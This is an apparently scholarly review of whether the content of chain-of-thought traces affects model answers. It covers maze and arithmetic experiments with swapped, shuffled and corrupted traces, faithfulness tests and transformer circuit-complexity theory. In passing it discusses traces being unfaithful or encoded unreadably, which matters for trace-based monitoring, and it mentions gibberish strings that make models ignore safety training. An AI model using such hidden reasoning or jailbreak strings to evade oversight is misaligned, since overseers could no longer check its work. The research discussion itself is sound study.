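In *Beyond Semantics*, the Pearson correlation between the length of the model's trace and that of the true A* trace over all five kinds of maze was 0.008 for the Wilson-trained model and 0.197 for the Searchformer-style model. Pearson correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, and a few runaway traces can badly distort it. Rank correlation, which measures only whether longer searches go with longer traces, was 0.41 and 0.51 respectively. On Wilson mazes alone, the Wilson-trained model's rank correlation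 was 0.98.

On Searchformer-style mazes, the same model's correlation was 0.02 by either measure. Palod and colleagues suggest that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data, and that the apparent adjustment to difficulty comes from approximate recall. But the model solved none of the Searchformer-style mazes, so all the trace lengths for them come from failed attempts. These lengths show that the model doesn't transfer its procedure to unfamiliar mazes, which was already clear from its accuracy.

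Evidence from larger models better supports the usual assumption. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, describe an earlier finding that the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces predicted how long people spent on the same problems, with an average correlation of 0.57 within tasks. They tested two of OpenAI's open-weight models on six reasoning tasks and found positive correlations in every case. Harder versions of arithmetic problems produced longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons. Critics of the earlier finding point out that such models also write at length about "2 + 2", and that similar timing doesn't imply similar methods.

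The type of training may explain part of the conflict. Hu and Wang cite a result in which models trained with reinforcement learning matched human response times much better (0.64) than models trained to imitate their traces (0.34). The maze models in the length tests learned only by imitation.

### What the swapped traces leave in place

Swapping breaks the connection between a trace and its problem, but each swapped trace is still a coherent search of some maze. A network trained to predict it still learns which coordinates are neighbours and how a search spreads. The training also makes the model write hundreds or thousands of tokens before the plan, which allows extra computation. The jump from 10.0% to 83.3% could come from either effect.

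Two controls would help to separate them. One would replace the trace with filler tokens of the same length, and the other would have the swapped model answer without a trace, as Dualformer can. The study includes neither, even in its appendices. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) likewise holds that showing a trace's content matters requires evidence that changing a relevant step changes the answer, and that an equal amount of extra computation without that content does not bring the same benefit.

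*Why2Speak* (2026) applied this kind of control to a model that decides when to intervene. Cutting the model's reasoning short changed many decisions, and replacing the missing part with neutral text of the same length changed even more. Keeping the first half of the original reasoning moved the decisions back towards those the model made with the full reasoning. The content had a modest but reliable effect, which the simpler test of cutting the reasoning short would have overstated.

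The appendix to *Beyond Semantics* also has a result that is evidence against the main finding. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A* steps written as English sentences. The table gives the share of test mazes solved.

| Fine-tuning data | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
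| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with their main findings, and stress that swapped traces greatly improved on the original model, which solved 1.3% of Wilson mazes. But training on solutions alone improved it just as much. Swapped traces did no better than solutions alone on Wilson or depth-first mazes, and did worse on the caves. Correct traces added 21 points on depth-first mazes, where every correct plan came with a valid trace, but they also did worse than solutions alone on the caves. For this model, at least, the correctness of the trace mattered on one unfamiliar kind of maze.

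### Evidence from questions and arithmetic

In a related experiment, the group fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models to answer questions about a passage (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*). Each trace gave the type of question and the relevant fact, and the researchers trained some models on traces in which both were wrong. They report that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems and that training on incorrect traces didn't consistently lower accuracy.

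These traces are a weaker test than the mazes because the answer doesn't depend equally on both parts of the trace. In one example, a model had to find where someone worked during a certain period. It labelled the relation "equal" instead of "during" but still picked the right fact. An error like that makes the trace incorrect but leaves in the information the model needs to answer.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) provide independent evidence in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, using a 1-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K word problems. They planted realistic mistakes in the training solutions, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and carried each mistake through the later steps. Given two attempts at each test problem, the model solved 43.61% after fine-tuning on correct solutions and an average of 13.80% after fine-tuning on corrupted ones. Part of that gap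 is unsurprising, since many of the corrupted examples also had wrong final answers. Training with GRPO then brought both versions to about 60%.

A model fine-tuned on eight three-line examples of wrong addition, such as 655 + 115 = 26, reached 69.30% after GRPO, compared with 35.00% for the same reinforcement learning without fine-tuning. Misra and colleagues conclude that the examples teach the form of an answer and that reinforcement learning then finds reasoning that works.

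This supports a narrower claim than the maze study does. It shows that the traces supplied before reinforcement learning can be wrong, but not that the traces the model writes afterwards can be, because the model may have learned from the reward to write correct ones. The result also may not hold for other tasks, since shuffled traces worked so badly for Cai and colleagues. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), including Kambhampati, limit the maze result itself in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, where they found that swapped traces worked on short arithmetic problems but not on harder ones.

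### The argument against calling it thinking

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) use this evidence in *Position* to argue that researchers should stop calling intermediate tokens "reasoning" or "thinking". They consider the description wishful and poorly supported, and think it gives users false confidence and leads researchers to study the wrong things, such as how to make traces more readable or shorten them so that a model "thinks" more efficiently.

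They support the point about false confidence with experiments on people. In one, participants who couldn't check an answer trusted it more when they saw a trace or a summary of one, whether or not the answer was right. In another, with 100 participants, Bhambri and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's traces were the most useful for training other models but that people rated them the hardest to interpret. Models and readers may therefore need different traces.

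Some of their other evidence is less convincing. They say that retraining R1-Zero to write more readable traces made it less accurate, but that loss of accuracy occurred in an early version of R1, not in the finished model. They also count Dualformer as a success with wrong traces, although its traces had missing lines rather than false ones.

Kambhampati and colleagues claim only that traces "don't necessarily have to have any interpretable meaning", not that they are always meaningless. They exempt a model's instructions to outside software, which that software must be able to interpret. When an answer has to be trustworthy, they recommend checking the answer itself, and they advise against relying on traces to monitor models in safety-critical settings.

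As an alternative explanation, they tentatively suggest that a trace works as an addition to the prompt. For a task $T$, there may be some extra text $A$ that makes a correct answer more likely:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid T + A) > P(\text{correct} \mid T).$$

Training would then teach the model to produce a suitable $A$ for each task, and $A$ would not need to be readable. They point to the strings of apparent gibberish that can make a model ignore its safety training. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati compares the process to mumbling to jog one's memory and calls what the models do "approximate retrieval", closer to pattern matching than to reasoning. However, the proposal also covers correct derivations, since they too are extra text that makes the right answer more likely, so we can't use the inequality to determine whether meaning matters.

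Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view in the same article, which appeared after an OpenAI model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Bubeck says that the model reasons "like a human would" and that anyone can read its chain of thought. But OpenAI released a rewritten summary, so readers can't compare the published reasoning with the tokens the model produced. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings about smaller models may not apply to the newest ones.

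*State over Tokens* offers a better reply, which doesn't depend on the text being readable. It accepts that traces are not faithful explanations but holds that they can still carry out a computation. It imagines a person whose memory resets every ten seconds solving a problem on a whiteboard, adding only one word between resets. That person might write results without the working, or use a private code. For example, they could compute the series 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 but add 10 to every number and write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. An observer expecting the ordinary series would mark every entry wrong, although the method works.

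DeepSeek drew attention to an "aha moment" in R1-Zero's traces. *Position*, by Kambhampati and colleagues, objects that nothing changes inside the model when it writes "aha", since the next pass differs only by one extra token. But the same is true when a model writes down a carried digit in a multiplication, and that token can decide whether the answer is right. An experiment would have to establish whether "aha" has a comparable effect.

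The reply is harder to apply to swapped traces. During training, a swapped trace has no connection to the maze, so nothing in training would lead the model to learn a private code for storing results about the maze. *State over Tokens* notes that each extra token slightly increases the computation available in a pass, whatever the token is. That could explain how the swapped models benefit from their traces, but the benefit would then come from the number of tokens, not their content.

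## Does the content of a trace matter, or only its presence?

If the maze models gain only from writing more tokens, an irrelevant trace should help on other tasks too. Researchers test this by changing one property of a trace and trying to keep the others fixed, but every design also changes something else.

| Trace | What stays fixed | What varies | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Problems and answers | The trace disappears | The model also loses extra forward passes and training text |
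| Correct | Problems and answers | Valid steps appear before the answer | Content, length and training text all increase together |
| Swapped | Format and typical length | The trace belongs to another problem | The trace still teaches general facts about the task |
| Shuffled | The tokens, including names and results | Their order | Useful results can survive in the jumble |
| Truncated | The steps before the cut | The later steps disappear | The remaining steps may already give away the answer |
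| One step corrupted | The other steps, in most versions | The content of one step | The model may repair the error or copy an answer stated elsewhere |
| Reworded at another length | The plan and intermediate results | Wording and number of tokens | The rewording may add checks, or be unlike anything the model would write |
| Filler | The number of tokens | All content disappears | A model that never trained on filler may be unable to use it |

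Training a model on altered traces shows whether it can learn a task without correct steps, while altering a trace at test time shows whether a trained model's answer depends on that trace. The results can differ without contradicting each other. For example, a maze model trained on correct traces might fail if it had to continue from another maze's trace, even though a model trained on swapped traces finds the path.

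### School arithmetic with checkable steps

In September 2026, Puduppully and colleagues tried swapped traces on iGSM, a program that generates school-style word problems. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is a section of intestine). The number of manatees in a salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees, and an estuary has 2 walruses. The task is to find how many organs a salt marsh contains.

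All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that each result is the remainder after division by 23. In simplified notation, the correct trace is:

```
ilea per manatee            = 18
manatees per marsh          = 3 + 18 = 21
salivary glands per manatee = 21
organs per manatee          = 21 + 18 = 16
organs per marsh            = 21 × 16 = 14
```

This problem takes five operations, the walruses are irrelevant, and the answer is 14. The generator records which quantities each step needs, so a program can check whether a step uses the right inputs and correct arithmetic, and whether the trace ends with the quantity in the question.

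The researchers trained networks with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations. The networks differed only in the traces they trained on. The table shows the percentage of new problems each network answered correctly.

| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
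| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

At 20 operations, the swapped-trace and no-trace models scored barely higher than a model that always answered 0. Such a model would score about 15%, because a zero anywhere in a chain of multiplications makes the result zero.

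The swapped-trace model solved 81.7% of the test problems, fewer than the 87.6% solved by the model that wrote no trace. Nearly half of the problems needed four operations or fewer, and both models solved almost all of those. On problems with ten operations, the no-trace model solved 58.2% and the swapped-trace model only 36.6%. Matching each swapped trace to its problem's number of operations raised the swapped-trace model's score on these problems to 44.3%, still well below the no-trace model. In mazes, by contrast, swapped traces had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 83.3%.

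Two published examples suggest why these traces didn't help. One problem asks about a shark's bones and the other about animals in a "newt nook". For both, the swapped-trace model wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, changing only the letters used as variable names, and then gave the correct answer. The network had evidently solved these short problems internally, and the trace it recited contained no information about either one.

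Correct traces, by contrast, raised accuracy at 20 operations by 65 points over no trace. On this task, the benefit clearly depended on content.

### Scrambled traces that still help

To make shuffled traces, Puduppully and colleagues replaced the opening sentences with one block of the same tokens in random order and left the rest intact. If we shuffle the first two lines of the manatee trace, for example, we might get:

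```
= 18 marsh per + ilea 21 = manatees 3 18 per manatee =
salivary glands per manatee = 21
organs per manatee          = 21 + 18 = 16
organs per marsh            = 21 × 16 = 14
```

The models learned to write jumbles of this kind themselves, so none of their traces passed the checker. Yet shuffling the first 10% did not measurably reduce accuracy, even on problems harder than those in training. The shuffling always extended to the end of a sentence, so the 10% setting scrambled about 21% of the tokens. With 30% shuffled, the model solved 74.9% of problems with 15 operations, about three times as many as with no trace.

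A jumble can still store results. In one example, two readable steps used the values 13 and 22 for quantities that the model had computed only inside the jumble, and both values were correct. In another, the model needed 19 but used 5, which also appeared in the jumble, and got the answer wrong. These are only two cases, but they fit the idea from *State over Tokens* that a model can keep its working in a form that people can't read.

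Comparing shuffled and swapped traces separates a trace's form from its information about the problem. Shuffled traces fail a validity check but contain that information, whereas swapped traces are well formed but contain none of it. In iGSM, moderately shuffled traces helped and swapped traces did not, so the information mattered and a readable derivation was not essential.

But with half of each trace shuffled, the advantage over no trace disappeared at 20 operations. With three-quarters or more shuffled, the models often failed to finish their output on the harder problems, so their near-zero scores don't measure arithmetic ability alone.

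### Correct answers after invalid steps

Even the model trained only on correct traces didn't always write valid ones. Among its correct answers, the share with invalid traces rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Puduppully and colleagues point out that about half of the invalid traces at 23 operations passed every check of form and arithmetic. A reader could find the errors in those traces only by comparing them with the problem.

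This does not mean that the model ignored its trace in a third of these cases, because when a step used the wrong quantity, the error usually happened not to affect the answer. In the manatee problem, for example, a model might add the number of manatees per marsh to the number of ilea instead of adding the number of salivary glands. The step would be invalid, but both quantities are 21, so the total would be correct. At 23 operations, 377 correct answers had traces that failed because a step used the wrong inputs. This kind of coincidence occurred in 234 of them, and in another 119, a later multiplication by zero erased the error.

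Validity was also strongly linked to accuracy. At 23 operations, about 94% of valid traces led to a correct answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones. A valid trace can precede a wrong answer because the checker doesn't test how a step combines its inputs. As problems get harder, a correct answer becomes weaker evidence of a sound derivation.

The study also re-examines the claim that models plan by working out what is relevant before they start writing. iGSM's designers based this on the fact that their models computed only the quantities a question required, but the training traces had also left out everything irrelevant. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces on 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

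They also changed a problem's question to ask about a different quantity, leaving the rest of the text the same. The original model sometimes still computed quantities that only the old question needed. Among correct answers at 20 operations, the share with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more irrelevant information. This weakens the evidence for planning but doesn't remove it, since more than 90% of the correct answers to the changed questions had no unnecessary steps.

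### Why mazes and arithmetic might differ

The two swapped-trace experiments used different tasks, networks and amounts of data, so any explanation of their conflicting results is a hypothesis. At least three explanations are possible.

**Serial depth.** Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the difference is how many operations must happen one after another. A new kind of maze changes the layout of a fixed-size grid, while a harder iGSM problem adds operations to the sequence. Once the sequence is too long for one forward pass, the model has to write useful intermediate results. This could explain why swapped-trace models coped with some unfamiliar mazes but not with longer arithmetic. It doesn't explain why a swapped trace helped so much on familiar mazes.

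A maze model has to write the whole path as its answer, so even after an irrelevant trace it can record its position at each move and use more forward passes. An iGSM model has to give a single number, and if its answer included the intermediate quantities, that answer would be a correct trace. The "solution-only" condition is therefore less demanding in mazes than in arithmetic. However, the solution-only maze model also wrote the path and still did badly, so this difference can be only part of the explanation.

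**Optimisation.** Swapped maze traces may help a network learn even if they don't help it answer, because it can still learn the layout of a grid from them. The solution-only model has to learn this from paths alone. The arithmetic models had far more data, with 100,000 training steps on batches of 512 newly generated problems (about 51 million problems), while the maze models had 500,000 mazes. A shortage of data would have hurt the solution-only maze model more. This explanation also fits Valmeekam and colleagues' result with a pretrained 8-billion-parameter model, which learned familiar mazes just as well from solutions alone. But that network was also much larger, so it might have been able to do more in each pass.

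Training networks on the same mazes with no trace, correct traces, swapped traces or filler of equal length could separate these explanations. In each condition, one network would give the full path and another only the first move, always from a fork so that the move requires a choice. A few training examples would have no trace, as in Dualformer, so that every network could also answer directly.

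| Explanation | What the experiment should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Serial depth | At a fixed grid size, networks trained on swapped traces lose accuracy as the necessary sequence of steps gets longer, and those trained on correct traces lose much less |
| What the answer spells out | Swapped traces stop helping when the answer is only the first move |
| Optimisation | Networks trained on swapped traces stay accurate when they answer directly, and solution-only networks catch up with enough training |

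More than one of these predictions could be correct. If filler worked as well as swapped traces, the extra passes would be the simplest explanation.

### Wrong traces in question answering

Pretrained models have already learned much of what a small network must get from its training traces. Bhambri and colleagues used two of them, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, in their question-answering experiment, with three datasets. CoTemp has questions about which events overlapped in time, MARCO has real search queries with long passages, and bAbI has short artificial stories. Every training answer was correct, even when the trace pointed to the wrong fact.

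| Dataset | Model | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp | Llama | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| MARCO | Qwen | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI | Qwen | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that correct traces don't necessarily improve answers, and the table supports this. But the experiment is a poor test of whether traces help because of their content, since correct traces barely helped or did harm in five of the six comparisons. The exception is Qwen on MARCO, where incorrect traces produced about three-quarters of the gain that correct traces did. Qwen scored so low there without traces that it may have been failing to give answers in the expected form.

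It's also unclear how wrong the models' own traces were. On MARCO, models trained on incorrect traces scored higher on naming the right supporting passage than models trained on correct ones (52.5% against 40.6% for Qwen, 43.9% against 21.4% for Llama). This would be surprising if the incorrect traces had consistently pointed to unhelpful passages. The measure may have been too lenient, or the supposedly wrong passages may often have contained useful information.

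### Changing a finished model's trace

Several standard test-time experiments come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had a 175-billion-parameter model write traces for eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They then cut the traces short, inserted mistakes, reworded them or replaced them with filler, and recorded whether the answer changed.

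Having a trace changed the model's answer on more than 60% of algebra problems but on fewer than 10% of school science questions. On most tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model depended on its trace more than the 175-billion-parameter model, probably because the larger model could more often answer without one. In separate tests on addition, models also depended less on the trace when the sums were easier.

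A model's answers can depend heavily on a trace that barely improves their accuracy. On questions from a Chinese civil service logic exam, the model's answers depended on the trace more than they did on any other task except algebra, but traces raised its accuracy only from 42% to 43%. The traces must have changed nearly as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

Lanham and colleagues replaced one sentence of a trace with a wrong version and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct trace multiplies these figures to get 7.2%. When the inserted sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6% and chose 4.67%, the closest option other than the correct one, so it had clearly used the altered step. The test is harder to interpret when the answer stays the same, because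 the model may have ignored the mistake or corrected it later. Rewording the traces made little difference to accuracy, and filler gave no improvement.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, identifies another problem with such tests. Worked solutions in popular mathematics benchmarks usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24", which can make the reasoning near the end seem more important than it is. When Garcia corrupted the last third of these solutions, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 97% to 21%. Corrupting the first or middle third did no harm. But once Garcia removed the answer line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

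Garcia then varied the steps and the answer line separately:

| Steps | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

Garcia concludes that the models mainly followed the stated answer. That is true of these two models, but the steps also mattered. When the stated answer was wrong, correct steps raised accuracy by 38 points for the smaller model and 31 for the larger. The steps have almost no visible effect in the top two rows because a model that can copy the right answer has little room to improve.

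The tendency to copy also weakened in bigger models. Given correct steps and a wrong answer line, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered 94% of problems correctly. On 60 synthetic problems whose solutions didn't restate the answer, corrupting the first third of the steps, which defined the quantities, cut one small model's accuracy from 80% to 3%. All these tests measure how models read a finished solution supplied to them, so they don't show how much a model relies on its own steps while writing them.

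### Which steps matter

A trace can also mix useful and useless steps. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for useless steps in nine models' own traces. After each step, they estimated from the model's internal states how strongly it favoured the correct answer. They focused on steps where this estimate barely changed, even though it didn't match what the trace had stated so far. In most of these cases, the model seemed to have already settled on an answer.

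They replaced one of these steps with text of the same length from another problem's trace. Across 1,733 traces, accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a nearby step or a random one lowered accuracy by about 2 points. That loss is still small, perhaps because the model could use the rest of the trace.

The results depended on the task. In a separate test, Li and colleagues cut traces short at these apparently useless steps and compared the results with cuts two steps away. Cutting there gave accuracy 8 points higher on a set of logical deduction puzzles but made no difference on competition mathematics. On PrOntoQA, a test of step-by-step symbolic logic, replacing a supposedly useless step lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. A network's internal estimate can therefore favour the right answer while the network still depends on the text,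 so the estimate alone can't identify which steps are dispensable.

### Longer traces with the same plan

Comparing long and short traces directly is misleading because models write more when they struggle. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, addressed this by sampling many answers to each question from the same model. They paired a short trace with one at least 1.5 times as long and used other language models to confirm that both followed the same plan. The model had generated both traces itself, so neither was unlike the text it normally produces.

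They tested 25 models, mainly on competition mathematics. Before they matched the plans, longer traces went with lower accuracy in at least one model. Afterwards, the difference almost vanished:

| Type of model | Accuracy of longer trace minus shorter |
|---|---|
| Reasoning models trained independently of DeepSeek's released versions | −0.5 points |
| DeepSeek's smaller models trained on R1's traces | +1.9 points |
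| Models without special reasoning training | +0.4 points |

Where longer traces did better, the extra text more often contained checks, such as substituting a result back into the original equation. Restatement and elaboration made no difference. This is only a correlation, and adding a check arguably changes the plan slightly, but it suggests that extra tokens help when they add reasoning steps.

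Wang and Reid also gave models concise and wordy rewrites of the same solution with the numbers hidden. By one measure, the wordy versions usually raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. In a harsher test that hid every number, the advantage typically tripled. Wang and Reid take this as evidence that well-written prose carries useful structure. Padding the concise version with irrelevant text didn't produce the same benefit. But the harsher test exaggerates the value of prose. A concise solution is mostly numbers, so hiding them leaves little to read, while a wordy one still names the quantities and explains how they relate.

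## What a model can compute without writing anything down

Puduppully and colleagues suggested that correct traces mattered more in arithmetic than in mazes because a long arithmetic problem needs more sequential operations than one forward pass can perform. Theorists study this limit by asking what a transformer, the layered network behind nearly all current language models, could compute with ideal weights. Their theorems are the best argument that some problems require written steps, but they also show that a pass can do more than one would expect from its number of layers.

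### Circuits of fixed depth

In this theory, a circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which combines its inputs into one output. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. A transformer layer processes every position of the text at the same time, so a longer input makes the corresponding circuit larger but hardly any deeper.

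TC⁰ is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates, meaning a number that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority votes. Multiplying two long numbers is in TC⁰, which fits with GPT-2's success at nine-digit multiplication after internalisation. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of sequential steps. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in P. Theorists believe that P is much larger, but nobody has proved that it is, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

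A transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. This result assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as inputs get longer. It also assumes that the precision of the network's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length, which is just enough to tell all the positions apart.

### How much each number of steps adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a transformer gains by writing first. The gain depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input length $n$:

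| Written steps | Steps when n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading of the input |
| Proportional to n² | About 1 million | Also whether one point in a graph of one-way links can reach another |
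| Any polynomial | Varies | Exactly the problems in P |

The second row includes a later improvement from *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). A logarithmic number of steps adds so little because a short trace has few possible contents. If the input has 1,024 tokens and the trace has ten yes-or-no tokens, there are only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible traces. A wide circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one the model would have written.

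A model that can write one step per input token can keep a running record. Suppose it must determine whether five cups are back in their original order after many rearrangements. It can write down the order after each rearrangement and then needs only the latest entry to continue.

For the last row, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each written token records one step of the machine. To find the symbol at the machine's current place on the tape, the transformer adds up the machine's past moves, finds the last time the machine was there and looks up what it wrote. The construction assumes an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which one position draws on others, and a small change to how each layer rescales its input.

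Li and colleagues use a simpler construction, in which each written token is the output of one gate in a circuit. For example, a circuit for "B and not A" takes two tokens:

```
Input:    A = 0, B = 1
Token 1:  NOT A          = 1
Token 2:  B AND token 1  = 1
```

At each step, attention retrieves the values that the next gate needs, and the rest of the network computes the gate's output. The model writes this output as a token, which is fed back in at the first layer, so each pass only has to compute one gate, however deep the circuit is. A circuit with $T$ gates takes about $T$ tokens. Unlike the Turing machine construction, this one can require a different network for each input length.

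Most of the gains in the table depend on unproved conjectures. If TC⁰ turned out to equal P, a sufficiently wide transformer of fixed depth could in principle solve everything in the last row without writing anything down. The cup problem is beyond a single pass only if some problem that circuits of logarithmic depth with two-input gates can solve is outside TC⁰. This is likely but also unproved.

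One version of this limit can be proved without relying on a conjecture. Real networks use numbers with a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32. Li and colleagues prove that with fixed precision, a transformer that doesn't write can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. Mathematicians have proved that AC⁰ does not contain parity, the problem of deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s. Such a transformer therefore has to write to solve parity for sufficiently long strings, and it can do so by writing the running parity after each bit.

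An experiment in the same study separates the information in a training trace from the computation that writing allows. In a control condition, small models learned to predict the intermediate result at each position of the input, but they didn't write these results and read them back. This training was not enough for a serial task, combining rearrangements of five objects. The control models' accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing, and only models that wrote their steps did well. But even shallow models in the control condition could add numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, a task in TC⁰, for inputs of moderate length.

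### Twenty links in about five layers

The TC⁰ theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length. For a problem of a given size, a fixed number of layers may be plenty.

Suppose 21 points form a chain, each linked to the next, and the model must find where the chain from point 0 ends. A network that follows one link per layer needs 20 layers. But because a layer updates every position at once, it can join neighbouring segments instead. Let $p_\ell(x)$ be the point that $x$ has reached after $\ell$ layers. Each layer computes

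$$p_{\ell+1}(x) = p_\ell(p_\ell(x)).$$

In words, each point looks up the point it currently reaches and copies that point's destination. The reach doubles every time:

| Layers | Links covered | Where point 0 has reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Point 1 |
| 1 | 2 | Point 2 |
| 2 | 4 | Point 4 |
| 3 | 8 | Point 8 |
| 4 | 16 | Point 16 |
| 5 | Up to 32 | Point 20, the end |

In the fifth layer, point 0 looks up point 16, which has already reached the end. All 21 points make a lookup in every layer, so this method takes more lookups in total but far fewer in sequence. A chain of a thousand links would need ten layers.

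Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, prove that a transformer can do this with little overhead. In their task, the model finds the previous occurrence of the last letter in a string, moves to the letter after it, and repeats this $k$ times. In "baebcabebdea", one hop from the final "a" leads to "b", and a second leads to "c". A transformer can make $k$ hops with

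$$\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers, or six layers for 20 hops, and the models they trained followed this formula closely. If a standard conjecture about parallel computing is true, the number of layers has to grow with the logarithm of $k$ unless the network is very wide. A one-layer model needs at least $k$ written tokens, again unless it is very wide.

Planning is harder than following a chain because each state usually has several possible next moves. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, extend the doubling method to graphs with branches. Their transformer keeps a record for every pair of points. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ mean that a path of at most $2^\ell$ links leads from $i$ to $j$. Then

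$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \text{there is a } k \text{ such that } B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j).$$

For a graph of $n$ points, the construction takes $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for 2.1 billion. It also needs $n^3$ blank tokens as workspace, which is about 2 million for 128 points. A 30×30 maze has up to 900 cells, so it would need 38 layers and 729 million blank tokens. A method designed for mazes, where each cell has at most four neighbours, might need far fewer.

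Doubling also works for any problem whose steps can be grouped freely, including the cup problem. The network can combine the first rearrangement with the second and the third with the fourth, then combine the results. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for about 100 rearrangements and 80 layers for about 440,000.

A model can, in principle, solve many planning tasks of modest depth in one forward pass. A four-number Countdown problem takes only three operations, so solving it without writing may require many parallel attempts but not a long chain of steps. If a model fails at such a task without a written derivation, the number of layers alone can't explain the failure, and the failure doesn't show that the task requires a written derivation.

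Some computations probably have no such shortcut. In a general circuit, a gate can combine several earlier results, and theorists conjecture that nothing like doubling can shorten the evaluation of every circuit. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) give an example closer to planning: finding the best plan in a Markov decision process, where actions have partly random outcomes. Under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits can't do this in general. The iGSM word problems resemble circuits because one step can multiply two earlier results, which may be why models needed correct traces on the longer problems.

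### What filler tokens can and cannot do

Even a meaningless token gives the network another position at which it can compute. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) show this benefit on a problem called 3SUM. The model receives several strings of digits and must say whether any three of them add up to a multiple of 10 in every column. Given 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because the columns of the last three add up to $7+2+1=10$ and $5+2+3=10$.

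If a row of dots follows the problem, the network can add a different pair of inputs at each dot. In the next layer, it can check at each dot whether a third input completes the sum, and then check at the answer position whether any dot found a match. Twelve inputs make 66 pairs, which the network can process in parallel. A four-layer model with 34 million parameters learned to solve the task perfectly with dots and failed without them. However, it learned to use the dots only when its training also included written traces that split the work into independent parts.

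Dots can't lengthen a chain of dependent steps. If the network computes a result in layer 3 at one dot, other positions can use it only from layer 4 onwards, and nothing carries it from the last layer back to the first. Generating the dots one at a time doesn't help, because the next token is a dot regardless of what the last layer computed. A token with content can depend on that computation and so carry its result back to the first layer. A useful written trace adds both room for parallel work and serial depth.

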